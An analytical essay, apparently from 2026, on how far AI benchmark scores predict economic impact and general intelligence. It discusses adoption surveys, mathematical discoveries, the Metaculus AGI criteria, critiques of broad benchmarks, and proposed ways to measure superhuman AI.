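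Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats the link between its capabilities index and real-world impact as an open question. Epoch AI hopes that a point on the index might one day translate into a certain amount of revenue.

### Use and profits in late 2026

About 25% of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports a rise of only 0.4 percentage points since the previous reading. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so older figures are not comparable. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%, according to UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис*, a Ukrainian summary of the Fortune article.

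In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. That share is higher than the Census figure because the two surveys cover different groups of companies. Both measures are crude, since a company that uses AI for one newsletter counts as a user, and "any effect" includes a very small one.

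Profit is also a poor criterion because it can miss gains that go to customers. If every accounting firm halves its costs with AI, competition may force them all to lower their fees, and their clients will get most of the benefit. Layoffs are no better. Employers blamed AI for 208,000 announced job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026, but an employer may name AI when the real reason is weak sales, and the figure leaves out jobs that companies never advertised.

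### Why high scores have had modest effects

By early 2026, graders preferred the best models' work on GDPval to that of experienced professionals, yet most companies were reporting that AI had no effect on their profits. The three main explanations have different implications for testing.

One explanation is slow adoption. Companies need time to buy tools, train staff and reorganise work, so the benefits will come even if the models stop improving. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026) reports that more than 80% of legal teams have broad access to AI, but less than a third are very confident in using it for legal work. Its authors sell generative AI training, but the gap is plausible. The large gains in Merali's study also fit this explanation, since they appeared as soon as people had the tools.

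But slow adoption cannot explain disappointing results among people who already used AI. The developers in METR's first trial had good tools and chose when to use them, and everyone in the medical study's chatbot groups consulted a model. If the benchmarks predicted usefulness well, the developers and the chatbot users should both have done better.

A second explanation is that tests leave out parts of the job. A developer has to understand a million lines of existing code and satisfy a colleague who reviews the changes, while a coding test usually supplies a clear problem and an automatic check. Using AI at one stage can also create more work at the next. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from 22,000 developers who produced more with AI, while review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than their output. A benchmark that counts finished code would record the extra output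 but not these problems. Epoch AI's polling suggests that people still mostly use AI for part of a task, as one would expect if it couldn't do the rest.

The third explanation is unreliability, because checking a model's work can use up most of the time saved, as OpenAI estimated for GPT-5 on GDPval. If this explanation is right, AI should help most where errors are easy to find. The Los Angeles assistant is consistent with this. It saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, which a highlighted quotation makes easy to verify.

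The three explanations can all be true at once, and the trials don't show how much each contributes to the economy-wide figures. A useful experiment would give similar firms the same AI tools and training, then record all the hours spent on a project, including review and later corrections. If the gains were still small, slow adoption could not be the main reason. A different kind of test would let AI run a whole operation. Epoch AI mentions Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, but a single case study is weak evidence about other businesses.

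### Discoveries that no exam contained

AI's results on open problems in mathematics are another kind of evidence. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. By July a counterexample found with Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which settles two other central problems in analysis. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

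These results rule out some of the usual doubts about exam scores. The models can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knew them. No organiser chose the questions to be hard for one model and easy for another, and mathematicians had cared about these problems for decades before AI could attempt them. The results also give mathematics exams some criterion validity, since most of these discoveries came within months of FrontierMath scores nearing 90%.

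These proofs are weaker evidence of how often AI succeeds. Companies announce the problems their models solve but usually not the ones they fail to solve, so three proofs might come from five attempts or five thousand. A list of problems chosen in advance would help. Epoch AI keeps one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of problems that may require a new idea. In August, before the proofs of October and November, Epoch AI reported its impression that AI's mathematical insights had so far all been of a kind that people regularly have.

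The other limit is the range of fields, since the clearest cases are in mathematics and closely related parts of computer science, where a proof can be checked line by line. OpenAI's model found its proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Unreliability matters much less with this kind of checking, because a model can produce a thousand bad proofs as long as the checker rejects them. Historians have no such checker and may argue for years about whether a new account of a famine is any good.

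## Whether broad high scores show that general AI is near

By the end of 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the best agents still failed about three-quarters of DAYJOB's tasks in healthcare and finance. Neither result settles how close AGI is, so people often look at the scores as a whole. If AI does well in nearly every field that anyone has tested, they reason, it must be close to general. The argument has four premises:

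1. The fields tested represent the full range of human competence.
2. A system's score in each field reflects its ability there.
3. A system that succeeds on the tested tasks would also succeed on untested ones.
4. The gap between its scores and full marks measures how far it still is from AGI.

Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, independently of the others, would have to put the chance that all four hold at only 41%.

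### The case for the inference

Preparing a model for a particular test is more expensive when the test covers many fields. A developer that wants a higher score in law can pay lawyers to write thousands of practice questions, but doing the same for SuperGPQA would require specialists in 285 disciplines. Improving the model's general ability would raise all the scores at once, so when scores rise in every field, a general improvement is a simpler explanation than hundreds of separate efforts.

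The largest developers may be able to afford separate practice material for hundreds of disciplines, though. If it cost $1 million per discipline (an invented figure), covering all 285 would cost $285 million. But a model trained on all of it would also learn a lot about those disciplines, so its high scores would still reflect broad knowledge.

Each new field also gives testers another chance to find a failure. If a system passes *n* randomly chosen tasks without failing any, testers can say with 95% confidence that it would fail at most this share of all the tasks:

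1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After ten passes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, but after 300 it is probably no more than 1%. A test can therefore support a claim about everything people do without including every task, as long as the testers draw the tasks at random from a complete list.

### The Metaculus question

Forecasters have used exam scores as part of a definition of AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces for a copy of the question on another forecasting site. A single system must:

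- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt
- reach "at least 75% accuracy in every task and 90% mean accuracy across all tasks" on MMLU.

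The leading models have averaged more than 90% on MMLU since 2024, so they meet half of the last condition. The 75% minimum is harder to judge because enough errors in one subject's answer key could keep even a perfect system below it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the audit by Gema and colleagues, lists virology among the five subjects with the most errors. One version of Llama 3.1 ranked 16th in virology on all the questions they checked, but first on the ones without errors.

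This also weakens the premise that each score reflects ability in its field. The argument from breadth depends on the separate scores, and the score in one subject can be badly wrong even when the average over all 57 is roughly right.

A companion question, Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), was still open in November 2025, possibly because of the 75% minimum. The leading models' averages had passed 90% more than a year earlier.

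Reaching a 90% average on MMLU did little to settle whether AGI is near. The median forecast on the main Metaculus question was still July 2032 in August 2025. By July 2026 it had moved up to November 2030, still several years away. Forecasters had good reason to expect a delay, because three of the question's four conditions have nothing to do with MMLU.

The question can also close if a system's developers credibly state that it meets all the conditions. A general announcement that AGI has arrived would not be enough. It can also close if a majority of a committee, made up of the question's author and two AI experts, decides that a system meets all the conditions.

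Even a system that met all four conditions might not persuade everyone. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would be unwilling to call the first such system AGI. Only seven people had traded, using play money, so the figure is weak evidence.

### Whether a finite test can stand for everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of test data can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum said to contain everything in the world. It has rooms for things like carrots and tall objects, but a door marked "Everything Else" leads back outside. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks of general ability also leave out most of what they are supposed to cover, and that adding more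 tests would not fix this.

One of their examples is GLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing. Another is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that its lead creator described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

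Despite such gaps, Microsoft called it an important milestone toward general AI when its DeBERTa model scored above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, in January 2021. SuperGLUE had eight tasks, all in English, and DeBERTa could not hold a conversation.

Raji and colleagues wrote about vision and language and deliberately set AGI aside, but their argument seems even stronger for AGI, which covers a much wider range of abilities. A finite sample can represent a much larger population if we know what that population contains. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions of voters from a thousand interviews for this reason, but nobody has a comparable list of everything people can do.

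Occupational databases come closest to a full list of the work people do, and both OpenAI and the Berkeley team started from one. Both then removed work done away from a computer, and the Berkeley team also removed work that a program cannot score. These omissions can inflate scores, because AI is often weakest at the tasks that are hardest to turn into a test. Suppose that testable tasks make up 70% of human competence, and that a system succeeds on 95% of them but only 20% of the rest. Its true success rate would be about 73%, but every published score would be near 95%.

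Defenders of broad tests can reply that medical boards also license doctors based on finite exams. But the boards can rely on how abilities correlate in people, and it isn't safe to assume that they correlate the same way in AI.

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and investigate broader abilities in other ways, such as audits, close analysis of errors and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Morris and colleagues' method of adding tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter is similar, because it uses a broad test to search for failures. The result of such a search depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many fields they covered.

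### Skill and the capacity to acquire it

A system could do well on every test and still be unable to learn anything new. One machine might have a separate recipe for each of 10,000 tasks, while another learns each task from a manual. Both could get the same score on those tasks, but only the second could learn a new one. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills distinguishes between the two machines.

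Gary Marcus made a related argument in 2023 against Shane Legg, who had defined AGI by typical human performance and said it was not far off. Marcus replied that generality means "the ability to cope with new things", and that a system trained on undisclosed data may be repeating what it has seen. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus extend the same objection to correct solutions of open mathematical problems, which they also do not accept as proof of general intelligence.

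A good reply is that testers can measure learning itself. GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. This makes one of Marcus's 2023 examples of a human advantage, learning the rules of a game from a modest amount of explicit instruction, much weaker. Models are also unlikely to work by having a recipe for every possible task, since they often solve problems that differ from anything in their training.

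The reply does not justify the inference from ordinary exams, however, because a high score in 57 academic subjects gives no evidence of how the system would learn a 58th. The reply also covers only the kinds of learning that someone has tested. Learning a game in an afternoon differs from learning a job over several months, and agents' small gains on the *Continual Learning Exam* left it unclear whether they could learn a job that way.

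Marcus and Legg also accused each other of moving the goalposts. Legg thought sceptics had begun to set a standard that most humans wouldn't meet. Marcus answered that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic, and that an AGI should do what people ask or recognise that it can't. That is a sensible requirement for a product but too strict for a definition of human-level intelligence, since people make mistakes and often don't notice them.

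### The last few points

The last 10 percentage points on a test can require more improvement than the 40 before them, so a system that scores 90% may have covered less than nine-tenths of the distance. Under the formula of item response theory, with a discrimination of 1, moving from 50% to 90% takes a rise in ability of 2.2 units. Moving from 90% to 99% takes another 2.4, and moving from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 more.

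The accuracy a program needs depends on the task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% might be enough for classifying irises, but someone planning to eat a wild mushroom might want at least 99%. Averaging the two results would hide that one program is useful and the other is dangerous.

Forecasters have sometimes expected benchmark scores to rise faster than they did. At the start of one forecasting exercise for 2025, the best score was 72% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Many participants expected about 90% by the end of the year, partly because benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI reports that progress stalled near 80%, and its reviewer doubted that faulty questions caused the stall.

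But models sometimes gain the last points on a benchmark quickly, as the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores showed, and errors in the answer key probably account for part of the remaining gap on Humanity's Last Exam. The gap to a perfect score can therefore overstate how far away general AI is, as well as understate it.

The average also doesn't show what kind of work remains. A system can score 95% by getting full marks in 57 of 60 fields and zero in the other three, or by getting 95% in every field. The first system needs three new abilities, which might take a research breakthrough, while the second needs to be more reliable at things it can already do. To say that AGI was near, testers would need to know which of these was the case and how fast developers were closing the gap.

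### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a long list of benchmark results. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, Live Science reports. He later said he thought "we're there". Jensen Huang wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived. His post also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells those units, so he has an interest in the claim that AGI has arrived.

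Huang had also said in March, six months before Astra came out, that AGI was here. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang answered "I think we've achieved AGI" and added that the company would not have to keep its value. Fortune (2026) later pointed out that his September post did not mention this standard. If AGI had arrived by March, Astra's scores cannot be what showed it.

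The AGI Society answered on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the past 75 years or so. They include:

| Proposed test | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|
| Turing's Imitation Game | converse as a person would |
| Lovelace Test | create something that its designers cannot explain from its design |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | solve improvised problems with whatever objects are in a room |
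| Wozniak Coffee Test | enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee |
| Robot Student Test | attend a university and earn a degree |
| Nilsson Employment Test | do the jobs that people are paid to do |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | adapt to computer-generated environments, whatever its speed or level |
| ARC-AGI-3 | work out unfamiliar games without instructions |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | succeed at eight or more of ten difficult tasks |

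In the society's table of tests, the evidence on Astra for ARC-AGI-3 comes from Astra's own results, but the evidence for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test comes from earlier GPT models. The society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also lists lower scores from OpenAI's own results, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

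Its main finding is that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, suggested in Information Age that there may never be a single test, because the G stands for "general". According to The Next Web (2026), Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. A few days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that an internal model more capable than Astra had found and Astra had then formalised and verified. Someone who added this proof to Astra's benchmark scores would be describing a system that did not exist. The OECD's level 5 has the same problem if different systems earn the ratings. Metaculus avoids it by requiring a unified system that can, for instance, explain its exam answers and report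 its progress while assembling the model car.

The boundary between systems is not always clear, though. A company could put a mathematics model, a writing model and a robot controller behind one chat window, and a customer might never notice. If the models could share information and together handle tasks that none of them could do alone, there would be a case for counting them as one system. It would be much harder to justify counting separate laboratory projects as one system.

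Even without an agreed test, some claims of AGI are more certain than others, because each definition can be checked separately. Astra was not AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns paid work, because it failed most of the tasks in DAYJOB and the Remote Labor Index. The chatbots of 2023 were already AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition.

The consulting firm Forrester agreed with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It had forecast a first stage of "competent AGI", which can work for days within a specific domain under close supervision, and it thinks this stage is now happening. But a system confined to a specific domain lacks the generality that most definitions of AGI require, so Forrester's agreement with Huang depends largely on calling such a system AGI.

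### Judging by a few hard feats

Some researchers would judge AGI by a few difficult achievements. A high average across many exams can hide a failure on one of them, and developers can prepare for the usual formats. Writing a great novel, for example, is harder to prepare for and offers fewer shortcuts.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, agreed on ten such tasks for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage set the odds at 10 to 1 in Marcus's favour, so Brundage would have to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to pay on average. He wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten. The table groups them by who could do them:

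| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| most people | follow a new film and discuss it; do the same with a new novel; learn the basics of almost any new video game |
| trained professionals | write short biographies without invented facts; write legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |
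| very few people | write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality scientific discovery |

Ordinary people and professionals can do only seven of the tasks, so AI has to do at least one of the other three to reach eight. Several readers of the bet objected that this is a test of superintelligence. Their objection is reasonable if AGI means matching a typical adult, since almost no adult could pass.

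Other readers worried that a system could succeed by luck. A system that writes one legal brief without inventing a case may still invent one in the next, and the bet sets no required success rate. Asked about ambiguous films, Marcus replied that the judges have broad discretion. This lets them reject a lucky success, but it also makes the result depend partly on who the judges are. For the book and the screenplay, one reader suggested mixing AI's work with prize-winning human work and asking judges to pick out the AI's. That would be a fairer test than asking them whether a book they know to be AI-written deserves a Pulitzer.

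Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges him correct, finding that AI could perhaps do the reading task but not four of the tasks. According to Diario TI, he estimated in September 2026 that Astra might meet one or two. That looks somewhat low, given Astra's success with new games and its work formalising a proof, although the tasks require handling almost any game and arbitrary proofs. The judges will also have to decide whether mathematical results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis count as Nobel-quality discoveries, and whether humans were too involved in producing them.

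Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a single-task test in which developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the proposal in October 2026 and reported that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

The 1911 date helps make the test precise. By then physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted. The system would have to combine these into equations that explain the extra shift. A good answer would be easy to recognise, and the system could not have memorised it.

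The test would be difficult to run. A single misdated textbook in the training data could reveal the answer. The surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models learn from, so a system might fail for lack of data. Failure would also be weak evidence that the system was below human level, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed too.

Success would be strong evidence of originality but weaker evidence of generality. Researchers once saw chess as a test of intelligence, and Raji and colleagues note that in the 1960s it led them to focus on search methods that suited the game and neglect other problems. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could only play chess. A system that rediscovered general relativity would be far more impressive, but someone would still have to check whether it could run a meeting or notice that a patient was having a stroke.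 Hard feats and broad tests therefore work best together, because feats show how far a system's ability reaches and broad tests can reveal where it is missing.

### Measurement above expert level

All of these tests use people as the standard in some way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI passes that standard. It uses "AGI" to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to mean one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything.

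They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since today's models are already superhuman in many respects. It would reach the human median in its weakest important fields long after passing the best people in its strongest. An average across fields would be a poor indicator of when it reached that median, because most of the average would come from fields where AI had passed human level years earlier.

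Scales based on human performance stop working above expert level. A percentile cannot rise once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, so a system slightly better than the best chemist and one a thousand times better would get the same rating. Exam writers need to know the right answers, and graders in a blind comparison need to recognise the better piece of work. If they can't judge either piece, they may choose the one that is easier to understand. METR's time horizons would eventually have a similar problem, since nobody can time people on a ten-year task before the models under test become obsolete.

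The human standard also changes, because people with better tools and education can do more. Genewein and colleagues give an extreme case: people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for help. To rule this out, they compare artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. To count as ASI, an AI would have to outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time.

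Nobody could measure that baseline. Even 10,000 experts working for ten years would put in 100,000 person-years, which at $100,000 each would cost $10 billion for a single test item. The definition clarifies the idea of ASI, but it cannot be used to score AI systems.

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it would make virtually no difference to its performance. Testers could at least try this definition out on small tasks. The legal assistant in the Los Angeles trial came close to meeting it on one narrow task, because students who used the assistant were barely more accurate than the assistant alone. Genewein and colleagues prefer their other definition, partly because people would still have to decide what work was worth doing.

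A scale that does not depend on people at all is possible in theory. The Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, adds up a system's performance on every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the system's expected reward on a task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each additional bit halves a task's weight, so simpler tasks count for more. The scale continues smoothly past human level to a theoretical maximum, the score of an ideal learner called AIXI.

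No computer can run AIXI, and no program can compute *K* for every task, so testers could only approximate the score. Most of the tasks in the sum would also be meaningless to people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the sum could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest, but then someone would have to list those tasks, which is the problem Raji and colleagues raised. Genewein and colleagues use the score to give the idea of greater intelligence a formal basis and do not propose it as a practical test.

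Testers can still compare AI systems with one another. Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no maximum, so they can keep rising as long as some systems fail tasks that others complete. Open problems in mathematics are useful for these comparisons because a computer can check a proof that no person was able to find. In fields without such a check, testers will first need a way to tell which of two answers is better when no expert could have written either.
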